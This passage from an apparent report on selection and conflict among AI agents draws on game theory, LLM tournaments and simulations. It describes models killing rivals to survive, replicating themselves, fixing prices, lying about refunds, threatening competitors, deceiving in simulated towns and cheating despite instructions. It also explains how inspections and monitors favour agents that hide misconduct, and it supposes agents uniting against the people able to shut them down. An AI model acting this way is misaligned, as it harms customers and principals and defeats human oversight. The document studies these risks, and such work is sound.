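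### Who copies what

Selection requires that agents differ and that the successful ones are copied more. With AI agents, the thing copied can be a trained model, a page of instructions or a file of notes. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The best-performing half of the agents survived to the next generation, and later generations inherited strategies from earlier ones. Agents that received in the final round never had to give anything back, so Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice per generation to keep luck from deciding who survived, a correction that markets don't make.

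Principals select agents by renewing some and dropping others, developers by choosing which models to release, and markets by moving money to the firms whose agents earn more. Agents can also copy themselves. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simple grid world where they could gather energy, share it, attack or reproduce. The prompt listed these actions but set no goal. In a run with plenty of energy, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially.

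These selectors measure success differently. A principal may judge agents by the jobs they finish, while a market selects for profit. An agent that wrecks its neighbour's work to finish its own looks good to a principal who counts only finished jobs, though a lawsuit from the neighbour could change that.

Selection among deployed agents changes how common each kind is, whereas training changes the agents themselves. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents are aggressive and that each finishes 20% more jobs than a non-aggressive agent. If principals reset the number of each kind every month in proportion to the jobs that kind finished, about half of the agents will be aggressive after a year. A developer that rewards winning during training could make every copy of its model more aggressive in the next release, before any copy has met a real rival.

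That calculation assumes that aggressive agents keep their advantage no matter how many there are, but they may lose it once they start to meet one another.

### Hawks and doves

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. The best-known model to come out of their work is the Hawk-Dove game. Two agents want a prize worth 4. Hawks fight until one of them is hurt, and an injury costs 10. Doves give way when attacked. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each expects (4 − 10)/2 = −3. These are the average payoffs to the agent in the row:

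| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

The outcomes have the same ranking as in Chicken, but here each agent always behaves the same way, and its payoff determines how many copies it leaves. If a share *p* of the agents are hawks, a hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*). These averages are equal when *p* is 40%, and every agent then earns 1.2 on average.

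If all the agents were doves, each would earn 2. But a single hawk among them would earn 4, so hawks would spread. If hawks made up 60% of the agents, they would average −0.2 while doves averaged 0.8, so the share of hawks would fall.

In general, the share of hawks settles at the prize divided by the loss from an injury. If the loss were only 5, 80% of the agents would be hawks and the average payoff would drop to 0.4. If it were smaller than the prize, only hawks would survive. Backups that only reduce the loss from an injury could therefore make agents more aggressive. Backups that also reduce what an attacker can win are safer. If they halved both the prize and the loss, the share of hawks would stay at 40%.

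**Retaliators** behave like doves until attacked, then fight like hawks. In a population of retaliators, a hawk gets −3 from each meeting while the retaliators get 2 from one another, so hawks can't spread. But doves do just as well as retaliators when there are no hawks, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once doves make up more than about 71% of the population, a hawk averages more than 2 per meeting, so hawks can return.

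Doves also benefit when retaliators keep hawks in check, but they leave the fighting to the retaliators. If 10% of the agents are hawks, doves get an average payoff of 1.8 and retaliators only 1.5, because the retaliators get hurt. Careless principals could easily keep adding hawks, which would gradually reduce the share of retaliators.

**Respecting the current holder** works better. Agents that follow this rule fight to keep what they already hold and give way to anyone who got there first. If each is equally likely to be the holder, two such agents average 2 each without fighting. A hawk among them averages 0.5 and a dove 1, so neither can spread. Agents often broke this rule in ClashBench, where newcomers took processors from running tasks. LeaseGuard enforces a similar rule on a single machine.

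The rule works only if both sides agree on who holds the prize. If both believe they are the holder in 10% of meetings, the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. The rule also gives agents a reason to grab anything unclaimed before they need it.

### Agents that strike on suspicion

The original game has no first-strike advantage. We can add one by assuming that hawks always strike first and that a first blow sometimes disarms its victim. The attacker then takes the prize unhurt, and the victim suffers the full injury penalty of 10. If the blow fails, the two fight on equal terms and each has an expected payoff of −3.

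A suspicious agent tries to identify the hawks among its neighbours and strikes them first. Otherwise it behaves like a retaliator. Whether it does better than an ordinary retaliator depends on how often it misjudges its neighbours and how often a first strike disarms the target.

If a first strike disarms the other agent half of the time, striking first is worth 0.5 on average and being struck is worth −6.5. Suppose the suspicious agent meets five hawks and 95 retaliators. If it spots four of the hawks, it gains 7 from each by striking first instead of being struck, or 28 in total. Each attack on a peaceful agent brings it 0.5 instead of 2, a loss of 1.5. It can therefore attack about 19 of the 95 peaceful agents by mistake, or 20%, before its losses outweigh its gains.

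The middle column below repeats this calculation for other first blows:

| Chance that a first blow disarms | False alarms at which suspicion stops paying | Neighbours' false alarms at which suspicion feeds on itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never pays | Never |
| 10% | 1.4% | 86% |
| 30% | 6% | 58% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | Always pays | 2% |

The last column describes a population in which everyone is suspicious and no hawks are left. If a first strike disarms its target half the time, an agent that strikes a peaceful neighbour still loses 1.5. But if that neighbour was about to strike by mistake, striking at the same moment saves 3.5. When the neighbours' false-alarm rate is above 30%, the agents quickest to attack do best, so selection makes everyone quicker to attack. Below 30%, the calmest agents do best and false alarms become less common.

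Fear can therefore persist in a population without any aggressors. Suspicion lowers payoffs even in a fairly calm population. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and no hawks, agents average a payoff of 1.05 per meeting, less than the 1.2 they would get in the original mix of hawks and doves.

The invented numbers in the table don't account for learning. Agents that remembered who had attacked them without cause could avoid the most nervous ones, so false alarms would do more harm to the agents that raise them. The table still suggests that limiting what a first strike can do is more reliable than improving the agents' judgement, since suspicion never benefits an agent when striking first brings no advantage.

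### Tournaments among language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models compete for places in a population of fixed size. Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents, made up of two copies of each of ten hand-written strategies, two of an OpenAI model and two of a Google model. Every agent played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none. After each of the five phases, strategies with above-average scores per move tended to gain places and the others tended to lose them.

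Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With the newer pair of models, the populations ended like this:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Most successful hand-written strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 7 copies of a program that guesses its opponent's strategy |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | None gained a place |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | 8 copies of a program that defects first, then copies its opponent |

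Cooperation can last only if there is at least an even chance of another round, as in the first section's repeated game. Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves when matches were long but in only 2% when they were very short. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves in the short matches, and defectors eliminated it by the third phase.

Oddly, the two models had almost the same average score in that tournament, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move. GPT-4o mini probably earned its points early, while other cooperators remained, whereas Gemini's average includes the later phases, when almost every agent defected. Selection depended only on which agents scored better at the time. The survivors ended up scoring about 1 point a move in a game where two cooperators score 3 each.

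The seventh tournament began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini, GPT-4o mini, the program that guesses strategies, and a program that moves at random. Matches were long, and all three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Claude was especially forgiving, but it still grew from four copies to five.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with models that are now old. They also rounded the number of copies, so a strategy with two copies generally had to score about 12% above average to gain a third copy. The strategies in the 25% tournament may therefore have performed differently even though the population did not change.

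Agents that can disarm each other with one command are closer to the very short matches, even if they expect to share a machine for a long time. The horizon also mattered in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, where Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of its games with a deadline.

### Two agents and no food

In Masumori and Ikegami's harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. Standing still costs 1 unit a step, and an agent that runs out dies. Either can kill the other and take its energy. In a second version, Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." These are the shares of trials in which agents attacked or shared energy:

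| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

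All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only about six trials. Masumori and Ikegami think that GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% may point to a real survival instinct, since it attacked less when it thought it was playing. But the same sentence did not change how often Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked. They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

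Agents seem to have made most of these attacks out of need. One reasoned that killing its neighbour might be the only way to survive, and noted that the neighbour hadn't answered its message. Another said it was attacking because it was low on energy and its neighbour had already attacked it.

Whether selection favours killers in this world depends on when new energy appears. Two peaceful agents that stand still both last about 20 steps, while an agent that kills its neighbour at once lasts about 40. Energy that appeared at step 15 would save both peaceful agents, but if it appeared at step 30, only killers would still be alive.

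Some models put their task ahead of their survival. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a lethal patch of poison, agents running GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, while those running GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in all of them.

### Training that rewarded business skill

The clearest evidence about training comes from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible in a year. In an "Arena" version, several models compete. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

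Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a partial explanation. Opus 4.7 had received training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and Anthropic discovered that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct. Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better but earned much less:

| | Final balance at maximum reasoning effort | Final balance at high effort |
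|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Without the training, Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. Resistance to exploitation and willingness to exploit others may be hard to train separately. But the two models also differed in other ways. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which Andon Labs suspects made it forget things more often.

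Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. It was acting as a retaliator, which protected a cartel at customers' expense.

Some of the old tactics then came back. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs doesn't say whether the removed training had been restored. Despite these tactics, Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, and GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude.

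Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5, describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on Anthropic's automated audit. Yet Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. A general audit can therefore miss how a model behaves when it competes for money.

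Models that often suspect they are in a simulation may behave differently in a real business. No agent in these tests disarmed a rival out of fear. The tests do show that the effects of training for success in competition can spread to conduct the developer didn't want, and a readiness to strike first could spread in the same way.

### Does selection favour selfish AIs?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will produce AIs that put their own interests ahead of people's. Natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and AIs will do both. Selfish species usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic towards other species. The most successful AIs will therefore probably have traits that people don't want, and if they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

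"Selfish" here describes a trait's effects, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AIs that help people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

Hendrycks's argument is about AIs and humans, so it doesn't directly predict war between AIs. Agents in a cartel, for example, cooperate with each other while acting selfishly towards customers. Selection could similarly produce agents that rarely attack one another but still serve people badly.

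One reply is that principals will prefer restrained agents because they live with the consequences. This is convincing when an agent harms its own principal, but less so when it harms a rival, since a principal who looks only at the bank balance would choose Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.8.

Liability can change that choice. In the Hawk-Dove game, suppose a hawk's principal must pay 1 whenever the hawk takes a prize from a dove. The share of hawks falls from 40% to 25%, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5. If the principal must pay more than 2, hawks die out. But if courts can trace only half of the attacks, the penalty must exceed 4 to eliminate hawks.

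Reputation can also favour restraint. If doves recognise hawks more than half of the time and refuse to deal with them, a hawk averages less than 2 from doves and can't spread. Doves lose nothing by refusing, because the hawk would have taken the prize anyway. This works for trade, where both sides have to agree to meet, but not against a hawk with administrator rights on a shared machine, which doesn't need anyone's agreement. An agent with a bad reputation may also be able to return under a new name.

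Andon Labs' results also suggest that a good reputation may depend on what others can see. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical deals, it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that it decided based on how easy each act was to detect.

The most hopeful reply is that people can govern selection. Farmers have bred docile cattle from dangerous ones. Developers choose what to reward, marketplaces choose which agents to admit, and groups of agents may enforce norms of restraint among themselves. Anthropic gave up business performance when it removed the harmful training, though it is working on training that would restore the performance without the misconduct. A less careful competitor could keep the harmful training, but rules that apply to every developer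 would remove the reward for doing so.

Trying to control which agents survive by catching the bad ones can also favour those that hide. Suppose that 90 of 100 aggressive agents act openly and 10 hide what they do. If each inspection removes 80% of the open agents but only 20% of the hidden ones, about 10 agents are left after two inspections, and more than 6 of them are hidden ones. Anderson expects the same among groups of rogue agents, where any process that removes some will favour the most covert and persistent. OpenAI once unknowingly wiped a message board its agents were using, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

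Anderson sees a similar danger in training. If misconduct still earns a high reward, adding another AI model to watch for it teaches agents to hide it better. Removing the reward, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, works better because agents then gain less from misconduct and have less reason to hide it.

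## Peace without a sovereign

Some neighbouring states keep the peace without a sovereign, which Hobbes thought was necessary among parties able to hurt one another. The five Nordic countries have not fought one another since 1815, according to *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (Fry, Souillac and colleagues, 2021). Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 without fighting, and Finland and Sweden settled a dispute over the Åland Islands through mediation. If AI agents could reach a similar peace, nobody would need to build an enforcer strong enough to threaten them all.

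### Security communities

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues published a study of what they called security communities, groups whose members have a "real assurance" that they will settle their disputes without fighting. In a merged community, formerly independent states join under a common government, as the American states did, while members of a plural community keep their own governments. An essay on E-IR, an international relations website, quotes Deutsch's conclusion that plural communities were "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve" than merged ones.

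This counts against Hobbes, because only a merged community has a sovereign. A common government can also fail to keep the peace. Fry and colleagues date the peace among the American states only from 1865, when their civil war ended.

Deutsch thought that communication held these communities together, so he measured whether trade, migration and tourism between countries were growing faster than similar dealings within them. Adler and Barnett, in *Security Communities* (1998), objected that such counts don't measure the relationships that the dealings create. In their account, states first find a reason to coordinate, such as a common threat. Power, shared ideas, dealings and joint organisations then reinforce one another while the states learn what to expect. Trust and a shared identity develop last, along with the expectation that any change will be peaceful.

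Members of a security community still compete, but they neither expect war with one another nor prepare for it. One member's precautions no longer look like the start of an attack, so the security dilemma fades. Two agents in such a community could each lock down its jobs on a shared cluster without alarming the other. Adler and Barnett think this peace depends mainly on habits and shared norms, and that a group that relies heavily on enforcement is probably not a security community.

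### What anarchy allows

Many scholars of international relations hold that anarchy forces states to rely on themselves and compete for power. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) agreed that states mostly behave this way but denied that anarchy is the cause. States treat each other according to how they see each other. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours. Anarchy permits war, but something else has to start it, such as a predatory state that forces the others to defend themselves.

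In a later book, *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt described three kinds of anarchy. States see each other as enemies in a Hobbesian anarchy, as rivals in a Lockean one and as friends in a Kantian one. He thought four things could move states from one kind to another: depending on each other, facing a common fate, becoming more alike and restraining themselves.

In an article also called *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Fiammenghi replies that Wendt's claim is only trivially true. If all states were peaceful and knew that the others were, they would not struggle for power, but no state can bring this about just by changing its own mind.

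The Stag Hunt allows both peace and war under anarchy. Wendt adds that players' dealings with each other can change what they want as well as what they expect. Two states that start in a Prisoner's Dilemma might stop wanting to exploit each other. A developer can change an AI agent's preferences much faster than this by retraining it, but whoever controls the agent next can change them back.

### Peace systems

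Fry and colleagues looked for clusters of neighbouring societies that don't make war on each other, which they call peace systems. They found 16 well-documented cases and compared them with 30 other societies, chosen at random from a standard list of 186. They then scored each case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong) on features that might help to keep the peace:

| Feature | Peace systems | Other societies | Statistically significant? |
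|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and values against war | 3.67 | 2.84 | Yes |
| Shared identity above local ones | 3.06 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Dependence on one another | 3.01 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Overarching institutions | 2.91 | 2.47 | No |
| Ways of managing conflict | 2.78 | 2.55 | No |

A machine-learning analysis also ranked norms against war as the best single predictor of a peace system. Overarching institutions came fifth of the 13 features it compared.

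The result for norms is partly circular, because a society that never fights its neighbours will usually look as if it disapproves of fighting them. The study also doesn't show that institutions are useless, since with so few cases it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers suspect that institutions matter more in larger, more complex societies. Some of their examples, such as Switzerland since 1848, have a sovereign.

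In Brazil's Upper Xingu basin, ten self-governing tribes from four language groups have kept the peace with one another. They trade, intermarry and hold ceremonies together, and they regard aggression as immoral. Five Iroquois tribes fought each other constantly until they formed a confederacy, which lasted more than 300 years. Its Council of Chiefs decided by consensus.

Trade usually grew after peace had begun, as it did among the Iroquois. The European Union is the only clear case in which the founders deliberately built up trade to prevent war. Salib and Goldstein's plan to make peace between humans and AIs through trade therefore has less support from history than from laboratory experiments.

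### Other explanations for these peaces

Realists, who put power at the centre of international politics, attribute peace to alliances, deterrence or a dominant state rather than to shared identity, and expect that peace to be temporary. Adler and Barnett quote Stephen Walt, who called shared identity a "weak reed" because loyalties can change quickly and family quarrels are often especially bitter.

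A dominant power probably helped keep the peace in Western Europe, where the United States has protected its allies since the Second World War. But the Nordic peace began more than a century before that protection, and the Upper Xingu tribes had no such protector. Nuclear weapons can't explain either case, or the long record of fairly peaceful relations in South America, which began before the peace in Western Europe.

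Democracies very rarely fight one another, so the peace might come from how the members govern themselves. But the Nordic kingdoms weren't democracies in 1815, and Adler and Barnett include a study of Southeast Asia, which scholars often describe as a possible security community without democracy. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of democracy might be a principal whose decisions outsiders can see and question.

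Of the explanations for peace without a sovereign, a common enemy is the hardest to dismiss. Fry and colleagues found that outside threats often started peace systems. Fear of Austria helped unite Italy, and threats from Spain and powerful Native American tribes gave Georgia a reason to ratify the US Constitution early. But a peace can outlast the threat that started it. Western European countries didn't begin preparing for war with one another after the Soviet Union collapsed.

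These cases show that peace is possible without any one of the four, but not how likely it is. Fry and colleagues looked for groups that had succeeded, so we can't tell from their study how many others tried and failed.

### Which mechanisms survive a change of agent

States change slowly, but a principal can copy, retrain or replace an agent overnight. This makes it easier for an attacker to escape its reputation, and repeated dealings keep the peace only if it can't. In the repeated game from the first section, which had a 60% chance of another round, an agent earned 7.5 on average by keeping the peace and 7 by always striking a partner that retaliates. Suppose that, whenever there is another round, there is a 20% chance that the attacker returns under a new name, so its partner doesn't recognise it and holds back again. Always striking then earns 7.6 on average, so the agent does better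 to attack.

Anthropic makes a similar point about agents in markets, which have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A record attached to the principal would last longer, since a company can't easily change its identity every night, though it could hide behind subsidiaries.

Shared identity among states has taken a long time to grow. When the American states wrote their constitution, people still thought of themselves first as New Yorkers or Virginians. A developer could train a common identity into every copy of an agent at once. But the next model might not have that identity, so Walt's objection is stronger for agents than for states.

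Inspecting an agent makes it transparent only until its next update. If a neighbour's principal changes its model once a month and a new inspection takes three days, the neighbour's current model is uninspected about a tenth of the time. The principal could avoid this gap by announcing the change and keeping the old agent running until the inspection is over.

Arbitration looks sturdier because two principals can choose an arbiter in advance and agree to accept its rulings whatever models they use later. The loser may not comply, though. Fry and colleagues mention that Colorado and Kansas would settle a dispute over water in court, but those states have a federal government above them. Without one, the loser will comply only if it cares about keeping the arbiter's help for future disputes. The Iroquois avoided part of this problem by requiring consensus, so no tribe had to accept a decision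 it opposed.

Copying helps habits of restraint spread among AI agents. If one agent reliably refuses to strike first, its copies probably will too, whereas people have to teach restraint to every generation. But these habits protect states partly because so many people share them. A president who wanted to invade a friendly neighbour would have to win over ministers, soldiers and voters, while one engineer may be enough to change an agent.

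Principals could recreate some of that friction in software. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) recommends controls that block an action unless certain conditions hold, whatever the agent thinks. For example, the shared cluster could refuse to cancel another team's login unless both principals had approved it. Like LeaseGuard, this would bring back a sovereign for that one machine.

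### Newcomers and members that change

A peaceful group has to decide whom to admit. It could put newcomers on probation, giving them no power to disarm anyone until they had behaved well for a month. This would deter an aggressor that can't wait. But if agents are easy to copy, a hostile principal loses little by waiting. It could start 50 agents today and have 50 trusted ones next month, so a group would do better to admit principals and limit how many agents each may bring.

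Adler and Barnett describe a similar test for states, whose standing in a security community can depend on how they govern at home. An equivalent test for agents would place conditions on the principal, such as publishing the rules for when its agents may retaliate and giving notice before changing them.

Existing members can also become dangerous. Suppose a group has 20 agents, each principal updates its agent four times a year, and one update in 200 produces an aggressor. With 80 updates a year, the group gets a new aggressor about once every two and a half years. If all 20 agents run the same model and receive the same updates, a bad update comes only about once in 50 years, but it turns every member into an aggressor on the same day. Separate updates produce aggressors more often, but they usually leave 19 peaceful agents to deal with each one.

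Those 19 need to notice the change and be able to respond. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematics problems. Their instructions forbade cheating, but some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Others tried to oppose the cheats but lacked the tools to stop them.

Agents may also ignore the one member that sees the danger. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that together pointed to the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups running the other models, even though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

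In another test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, without being warned that one was unreliable. As that scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. More capable agents may therefore be better at noticing that a neighbour has turned hostile, but this isn't enough for peace if they are also quicker to strike.

### Simulated societies

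Akkil and colleagues built five simulated towns, each with ten agents, and ran them for 15 days. The agents could trade, vote, make friends, steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. They all read the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four:

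| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many, until all had died within four days | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, and the most divided |

Avoiding violence wasn't enough to keep a town going. The GPT-5-mini agents rarely hurt anyone, but they didn't cooperate either, and they all died. The Gemini town had a lot of crime but lost nobody. The Claude town was peaceful, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of deception there, more than in any other town. Most involved agents that begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none left.

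The other agents in a town can strongly affect how an agent behaves. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions among other Grok agents, but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents went from no crimes to three, but three crimes in 8,168 actions are little evidence that agents become more criminal around others who commit crimes. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way.

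Akkil and colleagues report one typical run for each town and warn against using the results to rank the models, which were cheaper versions rather than the best available. The towns weren't in full anarchy, because a proposal with 70% support could change the rules or remove an agent, and the software carried out the result. The Claude agents kept the peace without one agent ruling the others, but they had institutions already in place.

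*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) seems to support Hobbes. In its simulation, nine agents running GPT-3.5 each had some land and ate one unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob someone. A victim could resist or submit to the robber, who was then supposed to protect it from others. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, robberies fell from 39% of actions before there was a common ruler to about 4% afterwards, while farming and trade increased.

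But the rules left the agents little choice. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its own subordinates with it, so power could only become more concentrated. Subordinates weren't allowed to resist their superiors, which by itself would have reduced the number of resisted robberies. The agents also couldn't form a pact among equals. The experiment therefore shows that a ruler can bring order, but not that agents need one.

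In Dai and colleagues' simulation, agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to unite under a ruler, compared with 21 in a standard run. The researchers think these agents kept repeating aggressive acts because they forgot the losses those acts had caused them. Peace among equals may need memory even more, since each agent has to remember who keeps its promises. An agent that replaced another overnight would need its predecessor's records and a reason to keep its predecessor's promises.

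### When peace costs other people

Agents can also cooperate too much. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same goods. Each paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. Customers prefer the cheapest seller, so in theory such sellers keep undercutting one another until they make almost no profit.

With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one of them argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Removing every direct channel didn't stop them, because they could still match each other's public listings.

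An agreement between shops to keep prices high works like a peace between agents that can strike each other. A price cut is like a first strike, and the price war that follows is like retaliation. Suppose three shops pay 10 for each item, have 90 customers between them in every round and agree to charge 14. Each earns 120 a round. A shop that charges 13 takes all the customers and earns 270 once, but if the others then cut their prices to 10 for good, it earns nothing more. Keeping the agreement is therefore more profitable than breaking it if the chance of another round is above about 56%. Unlike the shops, though, customers lose from this peace, because they pay 360 more in total each round than they would at a price of 10.

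In that game the shops' owners gain at their customers' expense. Elsewhere the principals can be worse off, as the users were in Anthropic's server experiment when losing agents abandoned their instructions. An agent that tends to avoid conflict might also give its neighbour 20 of its principal's 50 processors when it could have settled the dispute by bargaining.

A strong shared identity among agents could make this worse. Deutsch's communities grew out of contact between whole populations, and Adler and Barnett write that people in them become "citizens" of the wider community as well as of their own states. But a community of agents might leave out the agents' principals. Many peace systems began with a common enemy, and for agents that enemy could be the people able to shut them down.

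But peace between agents doesn't have to mean collusion, because members of a security community still compete. Agents could promise never to disarm each other and to accept arbitration, and still undercut each other's prices. Closing their private channels would be a poor way to stop cartels, since Anthropic's agents formed one without a private channel, and Chupilkin's agents went to war less often when they could exchange messages. Principals could instead require their agents to report every agreement, and forbid agreements that fix prices or hide information from people. Principals who profit from a cartel have little reason to enforce these rules, so a competition authority would also need access to the agents' records.
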